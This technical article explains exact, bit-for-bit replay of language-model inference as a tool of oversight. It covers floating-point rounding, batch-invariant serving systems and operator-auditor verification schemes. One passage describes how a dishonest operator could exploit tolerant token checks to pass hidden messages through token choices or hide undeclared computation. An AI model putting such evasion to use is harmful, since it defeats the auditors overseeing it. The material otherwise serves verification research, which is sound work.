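# Exact replay of an AI model's internal computation as a tool of oversight, and its conflict with the secrecy of model weights

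## What it means to replay a model's internal computation

Exact replay of a language model means recomputing one of its past runs so that every intermediate number matches the original down to the last binary digit. Replay matters for AI oversight because investigators need these numbers to examine the calculation that produced a model's text. There are too many of them to keep, and Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, calls storing them all infeasible. But if the operator, the party that runs the model, keeps a small record of the conditions of each run, someone can recompute the numbers when a question comes up.

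### How a model produces one token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each numbered in a fixed vocabulary. The model's weights, usually billions of numbers, store what it learned in training and stay the same while it runs. To produce a new token, the computer runs a forward pass, which processes the tokens so far through every layer of the model and computes a score for each token that could come next.

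Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion weights, is a convenient example because Cankaya reproduced its whole forward pass in software. The pass begins by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each input token. The vectors then go through 36 blocks, one after another. In the attention half of a block, the vector at each position takes in information from earlier positions. In the feed-forward half, each vector goes through further matrix multiplications separately. The intermediate numbers are called activations. After the last block, the model rescales the vector at the final position, and one more matrix multiplication turns it into the scores.

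Software outside the model converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / τ)

where τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. Then comes the random draw, known as sampling. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with probabilities 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08. In the simplest method the software generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the first token if the number is below 0.62, the second if it lies between 0.62 and 0.92, and the third otherwise. At temperature zero there is no draw, and the highest score wins.

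The chosen token joins the input, and the next forward pass begins. Attention needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so serving software stores them in a KV cache instead of processing those tokens again. Prefill is the stage that processes the given text all at once, and decode is the token-by-token generation that follows. A run's internal trajectory consists of its activations at every layer and token, in order.

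### The trajectory as a function

None of these steps involves anything mysterious, and that is what makes replay possible. One can write the trajectory *T* as

*T* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*, *c*)

where *W* stands for the weights, *x* for the input tokens, *r* for the random numbers used in sampling, and *c* for the conditions of execution, such as the type of GPU, the software versions and the number of requests that the GPU processes together. In ordinary mathematics *c* would have no business in the formula. It belongs there because computers round, and the order in which a GPU adds up numbers affects the rounding. The effect reaches the text. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the software routine that computes attention and got different text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts.

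*F* should return the same bits whenever all four inputs are the same. Cankaya found that this held on widely used, unmodified serving software, except for some compressed models whose GPU programs add numbers in an unpredictable order.

The formula lets an operator store a small record of each run instead of the whole trajectory *T*. This record, called a replay manifest here, contains the tokens, a seed for the random numbers and a list of settings (*x*, *r* and *c*). The operator must also keep the weights *W*, which are large, but one copy serves for every run of the model. The trajectory is far larger than the manifest. For a single text of 4,000 tokens, Cankaya compared 71 million intermediate numbers in just one attention block of Qwen3-4B with the output of real hardware.

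If an entry in the manifest is wrong, the recomputation still runs and yields a trajectory that looks as plausible as the true one. To catch the error, an auditor needs some trace of the original run to compare against. Cankaya suggests using a hash, a short value that in practice identifies a piece of data. The hash would be taken of one set of activations late in the computation. Nearly everything earlier in the run affects those activations, so a matching hash is strong evidence that the whole recomputation matches the original.

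### Playback, token recomputation and exact replay

People who build software agents, programs in which a model calls tools such as a payment system or a file store, also speak of replay, but often mean a process that doesn't run the model. They borrow the idea from debuggers, which record whatever could vary and rerun the rest. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats the model call as one of the things that vary, so the recorder saves the model's answer and later plays it back.

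Several recent tools replay an agent's run from recorded answers, without running the model again. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, which sits between an agent and the network, saves every exchange, and later feeds the saved answers to the agent with the network cut off. Replay was faithful in all 250 trials, which is less surprising given that the model never runs during replay. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system that bases the agent's whole state on an append-only list of events. When the agent's code sends the model a request during a replay, the software hashes the request and returns the answer recorded under that hash. Nakajima acknowledges that although the log replays exactly, a fresh run of the model may produce a different result.

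Playback is useful for answering questions about the code around the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) tests it on an incident in which an agent asked to trade about $1,000 of stock sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The software plays back the model's first answer but runs a repaired trading tool live, to show whether the repair would have stopped the sale. Chawla and Koul built only six such incidents and simulated the model in all of them, so the test demonstrates little beyond the mechanism. Playback also doesn't reveal the model's internal computation. The record holds a step's input and output, "not the work inside it", and an auditor cannot tell from it which model wrote the answer. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) adds signatures and timestamps, which help expose later tampering. But even its "exact" mode runs nothing and only reports whether the record has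 a fixed software environment and a seed for every model call.

In token recomputation, the auditor runs a trusted copy of the model on the recorded prompt with the same random seed, then checks whether the same tokens come out. *DiFR* (2025) uses this method to test whether a provider ran the model it advertised, and includes a small case study of companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how an operator can make tokens repeatable. Its serving software generates tokens quickly, recomputes them in a fixed order of arithmetic, and discards any that differ before the user sees them. A seed alone is not enough for either purpose, because the same seed does not guarantee the same output from a remote service or a local program, as *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns.

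Two runs can produce the same tokens even when their internal values differ. If rounding moves a token's probability from 0.6200 to 0.6201, a random number of 0.70 still selects the same next token, so the change isn't visible in the text. With a random number of 0.62005, the two runs would select different tokens and then diverge because their inputs would differ. The *DiFR* approach therefore has to tolerate small mismatches. Cankaya objects that a dishonest operator can exploit that tolerance, for instance by passing secret messages through the choice of tokens, or by running undeclared work on the same chips and blaming the resulting discrepancies on rounding.

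Exact replay must reproduce every activation bit for bit. If the log is accurate, replay can recover the values the machine held during the original run, such as the activations in layer 20 while the model wrote its 300th token. It also makes checking the operator's claim a pass-or-fail test.

Whether an auditor needs byte-identical replay depends on the job. Verma distinguishes it from two weaker goals: reproducing the same result on each task, and reproducing the same averages over many tasks. The averages are often enough for someone who only reports benchmark scores. A researcher who wants to know roughly how a model reached an answer could probably work with a close copy of the activations. The case for byte-identical replay is strongest when the operator has a reason to lie.

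### Operator and auditor

The auditor is the outside party that checks what the operator ran. The technical literature calls the operator the "prover" and the auditor the "verifier". It often assumes, as Shavit (2023) does in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, that the prover would gain by breaking the rules but will break them only if it can still appear compliant. Shavit has in mind both a government that oversees the companies on its territory and states that check each other's compliance with a treaty. In both cases, the auditor has no reason to trust the operator's log.

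An operator's claim about a run has the form *f*(*x*) = *y*, meaning that this program, given this input, produced this output. Replay tests the claim by computing *f*(*x*) again. A match establishes that the declared computation gives the declared result, but not that the computation was allowed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) distinguishes these two properties as correctness and compliance, and treats undeclared computers as a further problem. If a rule forbids a model from helping to design a pathogen, exact replay can confirm that the declared model produced a certain answer about a virus, and it can supply the activations behind the answer. Somebody still has to judge whether the answer broke the rule, and even a perfect replay of that run gives no information about another run that the operator left out of the log.

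Shavit puts the checks in the same order. The inspector first verifies that the record of a run is authentic, and only then searches it for violations.

### From flight recorders to recomputation

Proposals for such records predate today's language models. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal status so that investigators could find out why a robot caused an accident. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) drew on the aircraft precedent in calling for audit trails, which are traceable logs of the steps in a system's operation and possibly also its design and testing. They asked standards bodies to work out requirements for safety-critical uses, and noted that developers could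 already log code changes, training runs and all of a model's outputs.

A flight recorder stores measurements as they happen. This approach fails for a large model's internal computation because there is too much data to store, so later proposals store less and recompute more.

Shavit's scheme of 2023 is the clearest early case, though it concerns training, the process that produces the weights, and not the everyday use of a finished model. It works as follows:

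1. At random moments, firmware on each AI chip copies the portion of the weights in the chip's memory to the operator's storage, and records a hash of the copy where inspectors can later find it.
2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript that explains each hash they find.
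4. On a cluster of machines that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside, the two parties rerun selected segments of the training and check that these lead from one saved copy of the weights to the next.

The moments must be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy. Sampling also limits the number of inspections. For a training run the size of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, and an operator with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that about 3,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a chip from the run within 30 days.

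Shavit acknowledged a weakness in the scheme. Hardware noise makes two runs of the same training gradually diverge, so the comparison could only check whether the weights were close, and other researchers had already found ways to fake transcripts that passed earlier tests of this kind.

Since 2025, engineers have shown that much of this noise is avoidable or predictable. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, introduced GPU programs whose results do not depend on which other requests share the machine. According to *Vosti* (2026), the serving systems vLLM and SGLang and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have brought related modes into production. Cankaya showed in June 2026 that an auditor often does not need such programs if the operator records the conditions of the run. He also showed that ordinary processors can reproduce a GPU's rounding in software. By November 2026, *ReplayAudit*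 (2026) had reported bit-exact replay of stretches of fine-tuning (the further training of a finished model) for models of 7 to 14 billion weights, on matching hardware and software.

The better replay works, the more it conflicts with secrecy. To compute *F*, an auditor needs the model's weights, the user's input and a detailed description of the operator's software. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the evidence of what ran on an operator's machines as confidential because it contains business secrets and customer data.

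## Why repeated runs differ, and serving systems that prevent it

A computer that stores numbers in 16 bits keeps only a few significant digits, so it rounds the sum after an addition. When it adds several numbers, the total rounding error depends on the order in which it adds them. Most differences between repeated runs of a language model start with this effect, and all the systems that prevent these differences control the order of addition.

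### One sum with two answers

The 16-bit format FP16 uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. Its largest finite value is 65,504. At that size neighbouring values lie 32 apart, so the format has nothing between 65,472 and 65,504. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show the consequence with three values, *a* = 65,504, *b* = −65,504 and *c* = 1:

- (*a* + *b*) + *c*: the first sum is exactly 0, and adding 1 gives 1.
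- *a* + (*b* + *c*): the first sum should be −65,503, which FP16 cannot hold. It rounds to −65,504, and adding *a* gives 0.

Floating-point addition, unlike ordinary addition, is not associative, so moving the brackets in a sum can change the result. Many language models run in BF16, another 16-bit format, which covers a wider range of sizes than FP16 but rounds more coarsely because it has only seven bits for the digits. Kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU, commonly keep their running totals in 32 bits, which reduces the rounding errors but doesn't eliminate them.

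A forward pass contains many sums of this kind. Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products, often thousands, and attention and normalisation (the step that rescales a vector) also add up long lists of numbers. Engineers call such a sum a reduction, and they call the order in which a kernel adds the terms the reduction order.

### Batch size

To generate one token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, so serving software processes requests in batches that share each read. Requests join the batch as they arrive and leave it as they finish. Kernels adapt to the batch's size, which changes the order in which they add numbers.

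*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with a row of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If the row is alone in the batch, the kernel splits it between two of the GPU's cores to keep both busy. One core computes *a* + *b*, the other computes *c* + *d*, and the kernel then adds the two results. If the batch contains four rows, whole rows are enough to keep both cores busy, so a single core adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from left to right. With the values 65,504, 1, −65,504 and 1 in FP16, the split version gives 0 and the left-to-right version gives 1, while the true sum is 2. Splitting a row this way is called split-K in matrix multiplication and split-KV in attention.

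In 2025 Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified changes in batch size as the main reason the same request gets different answers. A GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data produces the same bits each time, and so does a server that receives exactly the same set of requests. But a user controls only their own request, and the batch size depends on the server's load.

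In an experiment, the company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each response was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 different responses, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

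Repeated runs typically agree for a long stretch and then suddenly diverge. *LLM-42* reports a test of 350 requests, each used to generate 512 tokens, first alone and then under changing load. The two outputs for a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch they had almost nothing in common.

Most of these differences don't matter to someone who only wants an answer. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of load. The wording of the model's response changed on 790 problems, and the final answer changed on 33.

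Batching also changes how the software divides a single request. The software may process a long prompt in several chunks, or reuse stored keys and values from an earlier request that began with the same words. Thinking Machines describes an attention kernel that processes stored and new keys separately, in blocks of 32. It needs five blocks for 80 stored keys and 48 new ones (three plus two), but only four when all 128 keys are in one list, so the additions are grouped differently.

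### Atomic additions

A popular explanation for why repeated runs differ is that the GPU's cores finish in a varying order. In an atomic addition, many cores add their results to one shared total. The hardware guarantees that every result is included, but it adds them in whatever order the cores finish, so the same kernel can give different results on the same data.

Such kernels exist, but Thinking Machines found that a typical forward pass contains no atomic additions, because a batch usually has enough rows to give each core its own. Where a kernel does split a sum, it can store the partial results and add them in a fixed order with little overhead. The compressed models for which Cankaya could not get repeatable results are an exception. Atomic additions are also more common in training.

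This matters for replay because an operator can record batch size. If races between cores caused the variation instead, a log could capture it only by recording the outcome of each race.

### Different generations of GPU

Running the same request on another type of GPU changes the arithmetic in two ways. Software libraries choose among many kernels for each matrix multiplication, and the choice depends on the GPU type. The tensor cores, the GPU's dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication, also round and add in ways that differ between generations and that NVIDIA does not document. Badash and colleagues computed the dot product of (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), which is exactly 0.002. An A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0.

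Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often a model's text changes with the type of GPU. They ran three models of 3 to 8 billion weights on four sets of maths and science questions, using A100, L40S and H100 GPUs with identical software, at temperature zero. In BF16, between 31 and 100 percent of the problems gave different text on at least one pair of GPU types, depending on the model and question set, with a median of about 85 percent. The lowest figure was for Llama-3.2-3B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. These figures include any difference in the tokens, so they are not rates of wrong answers.

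The percentages look implausibly high for errors in the last digits, but Cooper and colleagues can account for them. At each position, let *g* be the gap between the two highest scores and Δ the amount by which a change of GPU shifts that gap. The winning token can change only if the shift is larger than the gap. A shift in the wrong direction is needed, which happens half the time, so the chance of a change at one token is

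*p* = ½ E[ P(*g* < |Δ|) ]

where the average E runs over the shifts that occur. The chance that a text of *L* tokens diverges somewhere is then 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup>. In BF16 the median shift was 0.063 on a logarithmic scale where about 1 percent of positions have a gap below 0.1. That implies a *p* of very roughly 0.3 percent. At that rate a text of 300 tokens diverges about 59 percent of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about 95 percent. Across the cases where Cooper and colleagues saw any divergence, the formula's prediction was typically 1.5 times the measured rate, which is good agreement for such a simple model.

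More precise arithmetic reduces the number of changed tokens but never to zero, because the number of near-ties shrinks only in proportion to the error. Ten times the precision gives a tenth as many changed tokens. LayerCast, an earlier method that computes in 32 bits, reduced divergence to at most 0.51 percent of problems. But in its comparisons between GPU types, the gap between the top two scores was bit-identical at only 2 to 4 percent of positions. The method therefore nearly solves the problem of reproducing the same text but makes hardly any progress toward exact replay.

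Cooper and colleagues therefore fixed the order of additions. Their system, ReproFuse, uses the GPU's general-purpose multiply-and-add instruction instead of the tensor cores, because an industry standard specifies that instruction's result to the last bit. It chooses the kernel based only on the matrix dimensions and adds partial sums in ascending order. The matrix multiplications then matched bit for bit on all three GPU types in every test. Attention and normalisation still used ordinary kernels, and in comparisons with the H100, the gap between the top two scores was bit-identical at only 9.6 percent of positions.

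ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It has an inherent speed disadvantage compared with ordinary serving, which uses tensor cores that are at least ten times faster for some calculations.

### Different numbers of GPUs

Operators usually divide a large model among several GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, the common method within one machine, each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weight matrices. Some matrices are divided by output, so each GPU computes some of the output values completely, and the number of GPUs doesn't affect the reduction order. Others are divided by input, so each GPU adds up only its share of the products for each output value, and the GPUs then combine their partial sums in an exchange known as an all-reduce. With eight GPUs instead of two, there are more partial sums and each covers fewer products, so the reduction order for these matrices depends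 on the number of GPUs.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran Qwen3-8B on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 12 configurations that combined 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs with three batch sizes. The model gave a different output in each configuration. Changing only the number of GPUs changed its accuracy by more than 4 percent, though that is little more than one problem on a 30-problem test.

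The same experiment showed that the 2025 fix was incomplete. Batch-independent kernels still produced 7.87 different outputs on average, and with more than two GPUs, batch size affected the output again. The probable reason is the all-reduce, which adds together partial sums from the GPUs. Two partial sums give the same total in either order, because *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* even after rounding, but with three or more, the order can change the total.

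### Software versions

A new version of a library can introduce new kernels or new rules for choosing among them. Thinking Machines warns that its demonstration of repeatable arithmetic may print a different value under another version of PyTorch, the library it uses, although repeated runs under the same version print the same value.

Automatic tuning also causes variation. Some software times several candidate kernels on the machine it is running on and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran one such search on their three GPU types, and it chose the same configuration on every type for only three of nine matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on a single GPU, the choice changed for one of the nine, because the candidates were almost equally fast.

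Some differences had nothing to do with rounding. Llama 3.2's prompt template inserts the current date, so a test that ran past midnight compared different prompts without anyone noticing. This alone produced differences in up to 37.6 percent of cases on runs that would otherwise have agreed. A replay manifest therefore needs to include the tokens the model received, not just the message the user typed.

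### Kernels that ignore the batch

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same bits whatever the size of the batch and wherever in it the request sits. In a forward pass only the operations that add things up need attention, and on a single GPU there are three of them. Thinking Machines changed each one:

- **Normalisation.** One core handles a whole row. When the batch is small, some cores stand idle, where an ordinary kernel would split the rows to use them.
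- **Matrix multiplication.** One kernel configuration serves every batch size. It never uses split-K, and it always issues the same tensor-core instruction, since different instructions may add in different orders internally.
- **Attention.** The software first writes the new keys and values into the KV cache, so that the kernel always works through one continuous list. It then cuts the list into pieces of fixed size. An ordinary kernel that wants to occupy four cores divides 1,000 keys into four pieces of 250, and with more cores to fill it would cut them differently. The batch-invariant kernel always makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

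All three changes reduce speed, because they prevent adaptations meant to keep the GPU busy. The size of the slowdown is hard to determine from the published figures, which range from 10 percent extra time to a factor of ten.

| Measured by | Model and hardware | Software | Cost against ordinary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | vLLM with demonstration kernels | 62% more time (42 seconds against 26) |
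| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, four H20s | SGLang | 10–33% more latency |
| *LLM-42* | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 PCIe | SGLang, 2025 version | 24–36% less throughput |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, one H100 SXM | SGLang, 2026 version | 39–49% more median latency |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | SGLang, 2026 version | 1.59–6.34 times the latency per token |
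| Xin and colleagues | the same | vLLM, 2026 version | 2.83–10.3 times the latency per token |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3 | vLLM, 2026 version | up to 74% less throughput |

The reported slowdowns differ partly because some measure lost throughput and others measure added time. A server that loses 36 percent of its throughput needs 56 percent more time for the same work, which is close to the Thinking Machines figure. The company had made little effort to optimise the kernels behind that figure. Its first attempt took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42. The company also reports a loss of about 20 percent for matrix multiplication alone, but this varies with the matrix. In the *LLM-42* measurements, the same kernels ran 63 percent slower than NVIDIA's library for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

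The slowdown from deterministic mode also depends on the software version. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast in the version they used as in the older one on which *LLM-42* was built. By their figures, deterministic mode reduces throughput on one workload by about 17 percent in the newer version, compared with 36 percent in the older one.

The very large factors come from heavy load and from bigger deployments, in which the deterministic modes also use a slower all-reduce. If requests arrive faster than a slow server can finish them, the queue and the latency grow without limit, so the ratio is a poor measure of the kernels. When Xin and colleagues ran each system below its own maximum, the gaps they rechecked fell to roughly a factor of two against their own system, Detent. Detent, which works differently from the original fix, also has the lowest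 reported overhead, around 5 percent.

### One tree for any number of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels leave the number of GPUs as a cause of variation. Zhang and colleagues remove it with tree-based invariant kernels (TBIK), which arrange every long sum as a fixed tree. Suppose a sum has eight parts. The kernel always computes

((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + ((5 + 6) + (7 + 8))

A single GPU does the whole calculation. With two GPUs, one adds the left half and the other the right half, and the exchange between them (the all-reduce) performs the last addition. With four, each GPU adds one pair and the all-reduce performs the upper two levels. The additions and their brackets are the same in all cases. In general, if a sum has *T* parts and there are *C* GPUs, each GPU handles the lowest log<sub>2</sub>(*T*/*C*) levels of the tree and the all-reduce handles the rest.

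With both sets of kernels, all 12 configurations gave the same output with exactly matching probabilities. Together, the kernels increased the latency of Qwen3-8B on four H20 GPUs by 22 to 63 percent, and the tree accounted for 5 to 30 percentage points of that increase. Zhang and colleagues regard their kernels as a demonstration and expect further tuning to help.

When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another computes the training update, often on different numbers of GPUs. If the two compute different probabilities for the same tokens, training can become unstable or collapse. Serving systems that give the same results on different numbers of GPUs were built to avoid this problem. Although they weren't designed for auditing, the same property would let an auditor replay a run on fewer GPUs than the operator used.

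### Fast decoding with a later check

*LLM-42* criticizes batch-invariant kernels for slowing every request in a batch even when only a few need deterministic output. In one of its tests, a server was generating 931 tokens a second for 11 requests. When one request needed deterministic output, all 11 had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

Their alternative rests on the fact that most kernels use the same reduction order whenever the batch has the same dimensions. The software lets ordinary kernels generate tokens in whatever batch happens to be running, then checks them in a batch of fixed dimensions:

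1. Starting from a confirmed token, the fast path generates, say, three more.
2. A verification pass takes all four tokens at once and computes the successor of each. It always processes the same number of tokens, with dummies to fill any gap, so its reduction order never changes.
3. If the three fast tokens match, the software releases them, together with a fourth that the verification pass has computed.
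4. If the second one differs, the software keeps the first, replaces the second with the verified token and discards the third.
5. Either way, the keys and values from the verification pass overwrite those from the fast path. Without this step, small differences would survive in the KV cache and affect later tokens.

The check takes little GPU time because a GPU processes many known tokens at once far more efficiently than it generates them one by one. Checking a short window of tokens uses the GPU poorly, but a longer window wastes more work when a mismatch occurs. Recomputation rose from about 7 percent of tokens with a window of 32 to 46 percent with a window of 256. *LLM-42* therefore checks short windows from several requests together.

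On Llama-3.1-8B and an H100 PCIe, the server reached 911 tokens a second when one request in 11 was deterministic, within 3 percent of ordinary speed. When Xin and colleagues ported the system to newer software and made every request deterministic, its median latency was four to five times that of Detent. They are competitors, but they checked their port in six settings and found it within 1.1 percent of the original.

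The second figure is the relevant one for an auditor who may ask about any past run. Selective determinism suits a customer who knows in advance which requests matter, but in oversight it would let the operator decide, before the run, which conversations anyone can later reproduce. Replay also recovers only the verification pass, whose values decided the released text. The activations from the fast path, where the model first proposed its tokens, are lost unless someone also recorded the batch.

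### Padding the batch

CoRun, the system of Zhao and colleagues, relies on the same property of kernels but controls the batch beforehand. They distinguish two requirements. Let *F<sub>n</sub>* be a kernel that processes a batch *X* of *n* requests. It is batch-invariant if a request's result is the same for every *n* and every position. It is position-invariant if, for every reordering *P* of the batch,

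*F<sub>n</sub>*(*PX*) = *P F<sub>n</sub>*(*X*)

so that a request can change places without changing its result, as long as *n* stays the same. Most fast kernels meet only this weaker condition. CoRun makes it sufficient by keeping the dimensions constant:

1. Each prompt goes through prefill alone, so no other request can affect it.
2. Each decode step processes a batch of exactly 256, with dummy entries in the unused places.
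3. Attention does not use split-KV during decode, and the all-reduce follows a fixed tree, because these two operations are not position-invariant.
4. Each request carries its own random number generator, so that it draws the same numbers wherever it sits.

CoRun's throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode on Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3, a Tencent model. For a single decode step with 32 requests, Zhao and colleagues measured 19.4 milliseconds in ordinary mode, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels, so CoRun still took about two thirds longer than ordinary mode. Padding wastes computation when few requests are active, and with only one active request CoRun is slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch has more than 64 places. CoRun therefore suits large offline jobs better than a chat service with little traffic, such as at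 night.

There is little direct evidence that it works. For each model, Zhao and colleagues compared the outputs of 32 prompts run singly and in a batch, generating at most eight tokens per prompt. Texts often agree for a hundred tokens before they diverge, so matching text would prove little at that length, but the probabilities of the chosen tokens also matched exactly. Their proof by induction is a better argument. If a request enters a step in the same state, and every kernel adds numbers in the same order, the request leaves the step in the same state.

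### Fixing the choice of kernel

Xin and colleagues start from the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once their settings are fixed. The batch affects the result because the serving software looks at it when choosing kernels and settings. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang avoid the problem by keeping one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent keeps the fast ones and makes the choice independent of the batch:

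1. An engineer writes the rules for choosing a kernel as a short program in a restricted language.
2. A solver traces how information about the batch flows through this program. It looks for the fewest values that, if held constant, block every path from the batch to the choice. For attention on Llama-3.1-70B, three values out of more than 8,000 are enough.
3. A tuner tries the permitted constants on sample traffic and keeps the fastest set.
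4. During serving the constants never change. If a request violates one of the conditions, the server stops with an error and does not fall back on another kernel.

With this tuning, Detent's latency per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times the ordinary latency on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B with four H100s. On Llama-3.1-8B with a single H100, median latency rose by 3.5 to 5.1 percent. Detent passed all 26 tests of batch invariance, while the ordinary SGLang setup failed nine of them on Llama-3.1-70B.

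That speed depends on traffic resembling the sample. With constants tuned for short chats, one workload of long documents took more than four times as long as it did with constants tuned for it. An operator would have to retune now and then, and different constants can change the output, so the replay manifest should record the constants used in each run, which are only a short list of numbers. Without a serving system that prevents runs from differing, the operator would have to log the dimensions of every batch the request passed through.

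DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar approach, with batch-invariant kernels throughout training and serving, for models of up to 1.6 trillion weights. For attention, one kernel keeps each sequence on a single core. When the last sequences leave some cores idle, a second kernel spreads a sequence over several cores but performs the additions in the same order as the first kernel. For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's library with its own, DeepGEMM, and mostly gave up split-K.

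DeepSeek calls the overhead of batch-invariant decoding negligible but gives no figure. Detent, which also uses DeepGEMM, offers some support for this claim. Putting Detent's matrix multiplication and all-reduce kernels into an ordinary server added 0.6 to 2.8 percent of GPU time per token. DeepSeek's stated reasons are commercial: debugging, stable training, and consistency between training and use. They weaken the argument that repeatable inference is too expensive to ask of an operator.

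### Proving that a server is deterministic

All the systems so far support their claims mainly with tests, which can miss the case that matters. *Vosti* tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang more thoroughly than usual. Its tests varied the batch, cut prompts into chunks of different sizes, compared prefill with decode, and reused stored keys and values from earlier requests. Each test compared all the next-token scores bit by bit.

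Three of the four configurations passed every test on Llama-3.1-8B, but all four failed in every category on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model. On Gemma, vLLM's batch-invariant mode with FlashAttention-3 kernels matched in none of the 90 comparisons between chunk sizes and in only 5 of the 384 between prefill and decode. Some of Gemma's layers attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text, and the way the attention kernel handled that limit depended on the longest text in the batch.

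Of the four comparisons, the one between prefill and decode matters most to an auditor. The text of a past run is already known, so the most efficient replay feeds all of it through the model in one prefill. If prefill and decode give different bits, the auditor has to repeat the slow generation token by token.

*Vosti* is a serving system with a two-part, machine-checked proof of determinism. Determinism here means that if two requests have the same prompt and the same initial state of the random number generator, and run on the same configuration, their scores and tokens are identical at every position that both reach.

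One part concerns the server, which decides what to process and when, and which stored keys and values to reuse. The main claim there is that every stored entry equals what the model would compute from the preceding tokens with an empty cache. The proof shows that this is true at the start and that each step preserves it. The other part concerns the kernels. An automatic analyser compares two runs of a kernel, such as one with a single request and one with many, and proves that both perform the same operations in the same order on the request they share.

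This took about 65,000 lines of proof for 14,000 lines of server code. The system passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. On an H200, it decoded 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and slower than both vLLM and SGLang in ordinary use. Its prefill was also slower than that of vLLM and SGLang.

The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU behave as expected, and it covers only one combination of model, number format, software and hardware at a time. It also does not show that the server runs the model correctly, since, as its developers point out, a server that always returned zeros would be deterministic too.

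## Recording the conditions of a run and recomputing it on other hardware

An operator can also keep its serving software unchanged and record whatever determined the rounding in each run. The auditor then recreates those conditions or computes their effect in software. Cankaya argues that this method avoids slow kernels and adds almost nothing to the log, because nearly everything that affects the rounding stays the same while a server runs.

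### Random results and conditional results

A computation is non-deterministic if its result can change while all the conditions stay the same, as happens in a kernel that uses atomic additions. It is non-invariant if its result changes with the conditions but is always the same under the same conditions. Ordinary kernels are non-invariant because their results can change with batch size.

A tensor core's circuits fix the order in which it adds numbers, and no program can change that order. Software then combines the tensor cores' results, normally by fixed rules based on the matrix dimensions, the number format and the library version. But the order of atomic additions varies with memory traffic, clock speed and the chip's temperature.

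Cankaya looked for such randomness in unmodified copies of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, a popular library for running open models. He rented GPUs from two cloud companies, left all determinism settings off, and repeated runs on texts typically 10,000 tokens long. In Transformers, he compared keys and some of the vectors that pass between layers. vLLM exposes only token probabilities, so the evidence about its activations is indirect. Still, the probabilities would be unlikely to match exactly if earlier values differed.

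Repeated runs matched exactly when they used the same GPU product, software, number format and degree of tensor parallelism. Two cards of the same product gave identical results even when they belonged to different cloud companies. In one test, seven GPU products each processed the same prompt ten times, and every product reproduced its own results exactly. The H100 and H200 also matched each other, but the A40 and A100 did not, even though both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation. A log should therefore name the exact product.

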